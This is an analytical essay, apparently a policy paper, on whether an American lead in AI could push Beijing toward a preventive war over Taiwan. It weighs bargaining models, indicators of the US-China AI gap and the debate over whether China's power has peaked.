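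However, the signal was improving when Washington attacked. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. A government mainly worried about missing a hidden program could have given the inspectors more time. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, and they overstated the evidence. The condition above also leaves out false alarms, which mattered in Iraq. American analysts thought aluminium tubes that Iraq had bought to make rockets were meant for uranium centrifuges.

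Beijing would need much stronger evidence than Washington did in 2003. In the model, attacking without a signal is worthwhile only if the attacker thinks the probability of a hidden investment is greater than the cost of attacking divided by the loss it prevents. That threshold was lower for the United States because it expected to defeat Iraq within weeks and Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If a war over Taiwan had a cost to China of 0.3 and prevented a loss of 0.4, Beijing would have to be more than 75 percent sure. If the cost were greater than the loss prevented, attacking would not be worthwhile even if Beijing were certain.

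### What AI changes

Beijing can see American data centres from space, but not the algorithms they run, companies' unreleased models or most military uses of AI. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear arsenals, where states can count missiles. Most progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same systems and draw different conclusions about the balance of power. Each might then think it would win a war, which can cause fighting even if neither side fears decline.

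The dispute over how well states can observe each other's AI progress has been sharpest around Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). They want states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects of any state that tries. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat works only if the other side is likely to notice the attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that noticing is harder than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers could recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

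Hendrycks and a co-author reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rival AI projects. That is probably true, and such spying would raise s. But a spy who steals a model's code or test results learns little about how well a navy could use the model, and that military effect is what Beijing needs to detect.

The investment's potentially low cost is a bigger problem for deterrence than its secrecy. A secret nuclear weapons program costs a government money and earns nothing. American companies build AI because they expect to sell it, so its military benefits may come at no extra cost, or even with a profit. If the net cost, k, is zero, the condition for peace holds only if detection is certain. If k is negative, the condition never holds, because a company would still want the profit even if it expected its rivals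 to see everything.

Beijing then already knows whether the United States is investing. In the model, Beijing attacks if E is larger than the cost of attacking and stays at peace if E is smaller, and the threat of war does not change what the United States does. This is close to Powell's model, where power shifts regardless of what the declining state threatens.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the investing state has nothing extra to lose in a war. The United States does well out of the present peace, so suppose a Chinese attack would also do it some harm, H. The condition becomes

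(1−s)·E ≤ k + s·H.

Suppose AI yields a commercial profit of 0.05, so that k = −0.05, and E is still 0.4. If detection is certain, the threat deters as long as H is at least 0.05. H has to be at least 0.2 if s is 0.75, and at least 0.5, half of everything in dispute, if s is 0.5. So a threat against Taiwan could in principle make Washington restrain its AI industry, but only if Washington knew about the threat, believed it and expected it to depend on American AI. China does not seem to have made such a threat publicly.

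Washington would also have to control the AI companies, which may rush out a new model to beat a competitor without considering Taiwan. Kreps notes that commercial developers lead the field and have timelines and incentives that can differ from the government's. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes a similar point but predicts that Washington would take a more active role if China began sabotaging American projects.

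One could treat military use as a separate investment. Turning an existing AI model into a system for finding ships takes money, trials and trained crews, and it earns nothing commercially, so k is positive. But k may be small, because private investors have already paid for the model. If k is 0.02 and the effect is 0.4, peace requires a detection rate of 95 percent. Detection is also likely to be poor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, find that civilian and military uses of AI are closely mixed and often work identically. Checking how a rival uses AI would mean looking into its military and commercial secrets.

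### Does uncertainty make an attack more likely?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. States cannot tell what their rivals can do, what they intend or what they would fight over, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AGI to come quickly and openly enough for governments to follow each other's progress. She also hopes AGI could then help leaders predict how a crisis would develop.

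Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would make this period of ambiguity very long. Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. His forecast would make the period much shorter, though he thinks the speed itself is dangerous.

Debs and Monteiro's model partly supports Kreps. With E = 0.4 and k = 0.1, the chance that the rival attacks without any signal rises from 50 to 75 percent as s falls from 0.5 to zero. But openness prevents war in that model because it makes the rising state give up the investment. If the United States invested anyway because AI was profitable, openness would only confirm to Beijing that a large, fast shift was coming.

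Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist, notes that a declining state may risk staying at peace if it is unsure how much power it will lose. War is fairly certain to do it serious harm, while the decline might turn out to be small.

The earlier example, in which the American chance of victory rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one year, shows how much doubt it takes to prevent an attack. Suppose Beijing thinks this shift will happen with probability q, and that otherwise the odds will stay even. If it has to decide before it learns more, and cares only about average results, Krainin's condition applies to the expected American chance of victory, 0.5 + 0.4q. This has to exceed about 0.79, so Beijing should attack only if q is above 72 percent. The table gives the same threshold for other shifts, again with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95.

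| American chance of victory if the shift happens | Shift takes 1 year | Shift takes 2 years | Shift takes 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 96% | never | never |
| 0.9 | 72% | 83% | 94% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 66% | 75% |

These figures again assume that China gets everything in dispute until the shift is complete. If it gets only half, and the American chance of winning would rise to 0.9, the threshold falls to about 48 percent for a one-year shift and 53 percent for a three-year one. Beijing might then attack even if it thought the shift was only about as likely as not.

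A small chance of disaster gives China less reason to attack than the size of the disaster suggests. If the United States would otherwise have a 0.5 chance of winning a war over Taiwan, a one-in-ten chance that AI would make its victory certain raises that figure only to 0.55. The small chance could matter more if Chinese leaders feared losing power altogether and cared about that far more than about Taiwan.

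Waiting for better evidence is also risky for Beijing. In the three-year shift to 0.9, attacking stopped making sense within a year, so if Beijing spent that year trying to find out whether the shift was real, it might learn too late to attack. That would weaken its bargaining position but make war less likely. Waiting is easier if the shift has not started yet, because Beijing can learn more while its odds stay the same.

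Bas and Schub build this kind of learning into a model of war in *Peaceful Uncertainty*. In the model, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and update their estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift. Bas and Schub find support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states. But Beijing would have few precedents for estimating the effects of an AI breakthrough, so the result may apply better to ordinary military growth.

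Kreps's worry is most relevant if Beijing suspects a sudden US military gain that it could not detect in time, and thinks an attack would prevent that gain with few losses to China. Slantchev's point is more relevant if Beijing doubts that AI will change the military balance much, or can wait for evidence without losing its chance to fight. The heavy losses expected from a war over Taiwan favour Slantchev's view, because Beijing would need to be more certain before risking them.

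*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence on a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Uncertainty may be part of the reason, since a state that already has AGI knows much more about what it would lose. If the United States developed AGI first, it would be the state tempted to fight to keep its monopoly.

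## What Beijing could observe about the American lead

Beijing can learn a lot about American AI without spying. Companies sell access to their models, outside groups test them, and commercial satellites photograph the data centres. Most of this evidence shows how capable the models are. Before starting a war, Beijing would also want to know how long the lead will last and what US forces can do with it, but there is much less evidence on either question.

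### The gap between released models

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

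Other figures make the gap look very small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the index's figure as 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

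These figures can all be right, because a few percent can represent many months of work. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have scored on average 8 points below the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's top score in March was about 158, so 8 points is roughly 5 percent, but the index has no natural zero, so the percentage means little. Epoch AI puts this gap at four months, but at the leading models' long-run pace of about 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that such estimates differ because companies release models weeks or months apart, so the answer depends on whether one compares release dates or fitted trend lines.

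The gap also varies with the task. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which analysts thought could narrow the gap within weeks, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 1543 points, against 1574 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the points work like chess ratings, Claude would beat it only about 54 percent of the time. Kimi K3 was further behind in cyberattack ability, which matters more for a war over Taiwan. The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according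 to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

### Unreleased models

Chinese officials can find out what their own laboratories have not yet released, but they have to guess at what American ones are holding back. Suppose the best released Chinese model is seven months behind the best released American one. If American companies use a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for only one, the gap between their best internal models is ten months.

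The companies disclose some of this themselves. OpenAI's chart of its own progress, published in November, includes an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, its best released model (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Scientific results can also reveal an unreleased model. The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) used the chart's labels to guess which model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

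A company's unreleased model can look more important than it is. It may cost too much to run widely, or the company may not trust it enough to use it. A company that is raising money also has reason to overstate what such a model can do.

### Compute and export controls

In spring 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters, and China had about 15 percent. American companies have since kept outspending Chinese ones. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web, although the figures exclude Chinese state funding.

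Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, does not publish its output. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. A few months later, the press reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H200, so those chips would equal about 480,000 H200s. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans to put 550,000 newer Nvidia chips, each more than twice as fast as an H200, into one site in Memphis. That site would have more than twice the computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei aimed to make in 2026.

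The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of chips such as the H200 to China and began to review them case by case, with a limit on volume. It kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington allows. In November, Ahmed still listed export controls among the main pressures on Chinese laboratories.

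Beijing probably knows more about the compute gap than any outside analyst. It can ask Huawei how many of its chips work, and it has a better idea than Washington of how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled in or rented abroad. It can follow American compute through satellite images, power contracts and the quarterly accounts of Nvidia and TSMC. Beijing would find it harder to tell what the American chips are used for, because a data centre running chatbots for customers looks the same from space as one training a new model. Chinese companies have also partly made up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently, so the gap in models is smaller than the compute gap suggests.

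### The rate of progress

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

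Two days later the evaluation group METR published an analysis of the figures by Cotra and Denain (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

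Beijing could easily read too much into this. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a store of unused compute all at once. If so, the steep fall is a one-off and will soon level out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it admits is small.

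Models can also become far more capable with little change in loss, as happened in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that difference is about a year and a half of progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open models with the same loss, capability still rises over time about half as fast as it does among the best open models.

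On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Beijing can't directly compare it with OpenAI's, because companies divide text into different pieces and test on different data.

METR also measured progress at Anthropic directly, by sending staff to the company for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

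Anyone relying on public scores would have noticed this late, if at all. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's best model gained 8.5 points between August 2025 and March 2026, in line with the usual rate of 15 points a year. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, around the time companies began training models to reason at length, but one of its four measures showed none. The tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

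Faster progress also means that a lead of the same number of months represents a larger gap in ability. At 15 points a year, a seven-month lead equals about 9 points. If both countries progress twice as fast, it equals about 17. The lead reported in headlines could therefore stay the same in months, or even shrink a little, while the gap in ability grew.

### Signs that a lead is turning into power

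AI's contribution to AI research shows whether a lead can help produce a larger one. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much help the company's researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and the growth of compute has not sped up, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, results grow with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

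However, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The test results also come from well-defined tasks, so they may be less informative about messier work.

Beijing could follow some of this in public documents. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of progress because of AI. But public versions can differ from private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models may already have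 crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed from the public assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A Chinese analyst who read only the published text would therefore know METR's conclusion but be unable to check it.

US productivity growth is a slow and noisy indicator. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year during the internet boom from 1995 to 2004, about twice as fast as in the following 15 years, and economists took several years to agree that the boom was real. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman described the signs of a gain from AI as debatable and small. Even a second boom like the internet's would not alarm Beijing much. In the crude model used earlier, which ties the chance of victory to output, an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year raises the American chance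 by less than half a percentage point a year.

Military adoption is closer to what Beijing fears, but announcements are a poor guide to it, as the Replicator drone program showed. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial chatbots to about three million staff, which may save a lot of paperwork without making US forces better at sinking ships. China can watch American exercises in the western Pacific with ships and satellites, and it would get much better evidence from repeated trials in which drones find and hit moving ships under heavy jamming. But a new way of analysing signals from existing sensors might give it nothing to observe.

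The last sign is government control of the laboratories, or a sudden silence around them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. American AI laboratories are still far from such silence. OpenAI and Anthropic have just published figures that they used to keep secret, and Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in public over the company's limits on military use of its models. The laboratories have agreed with the White House to develop common safety standards, but this agreement falls far short of government control.

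Secrecy can mislead too, because companies hide things from each other. Beijing would have more reason to worry if several laboratories went quiet at once, their researchers stopped attending conferences and soldiers began guarding the data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government effort to build superintelligence probably could not stay secret, and that rivals who saw it early could interfere.

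### How quickly Chinese laboratories catch up

Chinese laboratories have matched every earlier American advance on Epoch AI's index within 14 months. In the best-known case, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with similar abilities, about four months later. The United States also has to stay ahead of many competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American laboratories with a changing group of dozens in China, so one Chinese company's failure is weak evidence about the others.

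Chinese developers catch up partly through their own research and partly by learning from American work. One way they learn from it is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. American companies have been trying to stop distillation, and Ahmed gives this as another reason Chinese models may fall further behind. If the lag grows once distillation gets harder, this would suggest Chinese laboratories had depended on it.

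Espionage can obtain unreleased models and training methods, which distillation can't. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A stolen model is useful immediately, but it does not come with the chips to run millions of copies or the skills to build its successor.

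Open publication has helped both countries. Researchers everywhere can read how DeepSeek trained R1, but American companies now publish less about their methods. Anthropic's redactions suggest that laboratories now think descriptions of how AI speeds up their research are worth protecting.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If American companies kept their best models for their own research, Chinese laboratories would have to copy older and older ones. The time between internal use and release therefore affects how long a lead lasts as well as how large it is.

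### Whether AI research by AI would break the pattern

AI that improves AI could make compute matter more than it does now. In Cotra's simple model, research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Suppose China has as many good researchers as the United States but a fifth of the compute, roughly the ratio in 2025. Its output is about 45 percent of the American level (√0.2). If AI does all the research, the amount of labour also depends on compute, so China has a fifth of the labour as well as a fifth of the compute, and its output falls to 20 percent of the American level.

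China would not necessarily fall behind at that rate, because a laboratory that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments, and a single stolen or published idea can replace months of research. Ideas also get harder to find, which slows the leader first. The model makes it plausible that the gap would widen, but we can't conclude from it that Chinese laboratories would stop catching up.

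The early evidence is mixed. Anthropic's progress has been faster for about a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Yet China's reported lag in November was still within its usual range. Either the acceleration is too recent to show up in released models, or China's progress is accelerating too.

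### Which signs would be alarming

| What it would show | Indicator | Latest reading | What would alarm Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lead is real | Gap between released models | About seven to nine months | More than 14 months on many kinds of test |
| The lead is real | Unreleased models | Ahead of released ones by an unknown amount | Results far beyond any released model |
| The lead is real | Rate of progress | Faster in 2026, for disputed reasons | A second year of acceleration, at several companies |
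| The lead will last | Compute | US stock about five times China's in 2025 | Chinese laboratories too short of chips to repeat known advances |
| The lead will last | Catch-up time | Four to 14 months | A major advance that nobody in China can match |
| The lead will last | AI's share of AI research | Large at Anthropic, but with people still needed | AI doing the most important research alone |
| It can be used in war | Cyber ability | 76 percent against 32 percent in July | Repeated American break-ins to military networks |
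| It can be used in war | Military adoption | Mostly office software and small numbers of drones | Trials that regularly find and hit moving ships |
| It can be used in war | Government control | Companies still publish and argue with the Pentagon | Several laboratories going silent together |
| It can be used in war, but only slowly | US productivity growth | No clear gain | Several years of growth well above 3 percent |

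The most alarming combination would be one sign from each group. Beijing would have reason to expect a large, lasting shift that would affect Taiwan if American laboratories kept accelerating but stopped releasing their best models, Chinese laboratories failed to match the last advance they had seen, and US forces began to succeed in realistic trials against ships. Without the successful trials, Beijing would mainly know that American companies were ahead in AI. If Chinese laboratories were still catching up, it could expect its own forces to have the same technology within about a year.

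These signs would appear at different times. Falling loss could come first, since even the largest training runs take only three or four months, but Beijing would learn of it only if the companies published it or spies reported it. Beijing would need more than a year to confirm that Chinese laboratories had failed to catch up, because they have previously taken as long as 14 months to catch up. If the new American strength depended on drones, Beijing could probably see factories and trials a year or more before there were enough drones to change the odds. If it depended on software for sensors the United States already has, Beijing might see no clear sign until American forces used the software.

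## Whether China is peaking, and how AI changes the argument

Some American scholars already thought that China was near the peak of its power for reasons unrelated to AI, and that this made an attack on Taiwan more likely. The best-known version of this argument comes from the historian Hal Brands and the political scientist Michael Beckley. In *China Is a Declining Power* (2021), they reject the idea that great wars come mainly from a rising power overtaking an established one. They think the dangerous moment is when a country's relative power is peaking and will soon fall. This applies to China only if its growth is slowing for lasting reasons, its population is shrinking, its rivals are combining against it, and countries in that position become more aggressive.

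### The case that China has peaked

Beckley writes in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that China's official growth rate fell from 15 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019, and that many economists put the true rate at about half the official one. He argues that much of this growth came from borrowing and created little wealth. More than a fifth of homes stood empty, and productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) fell by more than 10 percent over a decade.

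The trend has continued recently. Official growth was 5 percent in 2025, although investment in buildings and equipment shrank by 3.8 percent. The government's target for 2026, 4.5 to 5 percent, is the lowest since the early 1990s. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts growth of 4.5 percent and the Singaporean bank DBS 4.3 percent, as reported in Global Times' *Foreign financial institutions bullish on China’s 2027 growth* (2026).

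China's population fell by about 3.4 million in 2025, to 1.405 billion. Births fell to 7.9 million, less than half the number in 2017. *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* quotes Brands and Beckley's estimate that between 2020 and 2035 China will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million senior citizens. That is a loss of roughly 7 percent of the workforce, or half a percent a year. The decline will affect the army later than the economy, because the large cohort born in 2016 turns 18 in 2034 and the small one born in 2025 not until 2043.

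Beckley argues that China's rivals are combining against it. He cites thousands of new trade barriers and the cooperation of the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan in keeping advanced chips from China. Japan has raised its defence spending to about 2 percent of GDP, and Taiwan's government plans to reach 5 percent by 2030. But this part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2021, because Washington has since put tariffs on its allies and delayed arms for Taiwan.

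The claim about aggression rests on history. Beckley looked for great powers that grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade and whose average growth then fell by half or more over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen in the past 150 years, and says that none quietly accepted slower growth.

| Power | When growth slowed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Late 19th century | Built a large navy, fought Spain and annexed territory |
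| Russia | Late 19th century | Occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria |
| Germany and Japan | Between the world wars | Turned to dictatorship and conquest |
| France | 1970s | Intervened militarily in its former African colonies |
| Japan | 1970s | Bought foreign companies, enlarged its forces and patrolled sea lanes |
| Russia | After 2009 | Put pressure on its neighbours and annexed Crimea |

Beckley argues that rapid growth raises a country's ambitions and its people's expectations, and alarms its rivals. When growth slows, leaders fear unrest at home and pressure from abroad. Economic reform is slow and hurts powerful groups, so expansion looks easier. He expects the most violent response from state-dominated economies that are losing access to foreign markets. Japan conquered territory when markets closed in the 1930s, but mostly invested and traded when they were open in the 1970s. China's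 economy is state-dominated and faces growing protectionism, which puts it nearer to the violent cases.

### Doubts about the historical pattern

Beckley's definition of expansion is very broad, covering both Japanese companies buying mines in the 1970s and the Japanese army invading China in the 1930s. Of the powers in the table, only interwar Germany and Japan went on to start a war with other great powers. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that a slowing China will be more assertive than that it will attack Taiwan and risk fighting the United States.

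A review of Brands and Beckley's book in Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed its focus on a China that is levelling off, but called its conclusions from Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 the most open to challenge. Germany's economy was still growing well in 1914, and leaders in both countries expected their rivals' actions to weaken their position sharply within about three years. Their fear was closer to fear of an American breakthrough in AI than to fear of an ageing population.

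In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley acknowledged some reasons for hope. He mentioned studies suggesting that older, more indebted societies are less willing to fight abroad. He also pointed out that Germany recovered from defeat in 1918 and threatened Europe again 20 years later because its population and economy were growing. China could not count on such growth, so a failed invasion might damage it more than defeat damaged earlier powers. Beckley still thinks that slowing powers "don't mellow out", and he is more worried about China's behaviour than impressed by its strength.

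### Whether China has peaked

Whether China is peaking depends partly on how one compares its economy with America's. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from about three-quarters of the size of America's in 2021 to a little under two-thirds in 2025. Much of that fall came from American inflation, flat or falling Chinese prices and a weaker yuan. In real terms, China is still growing faster. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in July that China would grow 4.6 percent in 2026 (China Daily, *AI can restore confidence, unlock growth*, 2026), and it expects 2.3 percent for the United States (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Real growth is probably more relevant to a war, since the PLA buys mostly Chinese weapons at Chinese prices. But if China's true growth is only half the official rate, as the economists Beckley cites believe, it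 has stopped catching up.

Medeiros (2024) argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country can peak economically without peaking geopolitically. China is still the world's largest exporter, refines more than half of many critical minerals and is expanding its nuclear forces quickly. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025 and 7 percent in 2026, faster than the economy, and its third aircraft carrier entered service in November 2025. A country can sustain such a build-up for many years after its growth slows. The *Foreign Affairs* article "China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power" concludes that Beijing has no need to rush on Taiwan.

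Medeiros also doubts that leaders would recognise a peak until years afterwards, and they would not start a preventive war over a decline they do not expect. He sees little evidence that Xi expects China to decline. Xi regards the shrinking property sector as a painful but necessary step towards an economy built on technology and manufacturing, and has accepted slower growth to get there.

Xi publicly rejected the theory in March 2024, when he told American executives that China "will not peak due to the 'China Peak Theory' now". *Organizing American Policy*, drawing on private conversations with Chinese officials and experts, reports that most of the leadership thinks the United States is in relative decline. But some of China's leading experts on the United States, including Wang Jisi and Yan Xuetong, warn against underestimating American resilience, and an American lead in AI would strengthen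 their case.

Xi would have reason to hide any doubts about China's continued rise, since his legitimacy depends on it, so his actions are better evidence than his speeches. They do not look like the actions of a leader who thinks he has to fight soon. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, after removing many other commanders. A purge like this may make the army more obedient in the long run, but it would make little sense shortly before an invasion.

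### How hard an invasion would still be

Even a government sure of its decline would need a reasonable chance of success to justify an attack. In the ChinaTalk interview, the defence scholar Jared McKinney compares an invasion of Taiwan with the one American planners considered in 1944, when Japan held the island with 98,000 soldiers. The planners wanted three attackers for every defender, or about 300,000 men, and the United States decided the operation would require too much. Taiwan now has about 169,000 active troops, so at the same ratio China would need about half a million. McKinney estimates that China would have to land 50,000 troops a day, and many of them would die on the way.

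If Taiwan turned its 1.5 million nominal reservists into usable soldiers, China would need about five million troops to meet the ratio, more than twice the PLA's active-duty force. The ratio is only a rough guide, since China could bombard or blockade the island first. But China's slowing growth doesn't reduce any of these difficulties.

McKinney agrees with Brands and Beckley that China may have a window for attack, but for a reason that has little to do with births or debt. China started modernising its forces in the 1990s, and the results began to appear around 2014. The United States, Taiwan and Japan responded late, and the window closes around 2030, when much of their new equipment arrives, such as the American B-21 bomber and Japan's long-range missiles. Beckley similarly told Tufts Now (2022) that China had an opportunity this decade because its opponents had not yet adapted to its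 military strategy. China could keep the window open longer by continuing to modernise, and Taiwan could close it sooner with mines, drones and mobile missiles.

### What AI has done for growth so far

AI could speed up China's relative decline if it raised American productivity and research output much faster than China's. That has not happened yet. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but most of it went on imported equipment, which does not add to American output. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

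These figures measure extra spending and leave out any gain from workers using AI to produce more, which would matter more to the balance of power. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only a small gain so far, as Furman does. It attributes the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. According to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, Furman forecast in July that American productivity growth would rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley expect. Even if China gained nothing comparable, one extra percentage point a year would shift the odds over Taiwan more slowly than the second internet boom considered earlier.

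China is gaining from AI too. Lu Zhe, chief economist at the brokerage Soochow Securities, estimates in 第一财经's *AI如何拉动中国经济* (2026) that AI adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to Chinese growth. He puts AI's share of growth at under 10 percent in China and 15 to 20 percent in the United States. The American economy grows only about half as fast, so AI's larger share there also comes to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points.

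Part of China's gain comes from selling equipment for other countries' AI. Lu finds that exports of AI-related products rose by 37 percent in the first four months of 2026 and accounted for 44 percent of China's export growth. A war over Taiwan would put much of that trade at risk.

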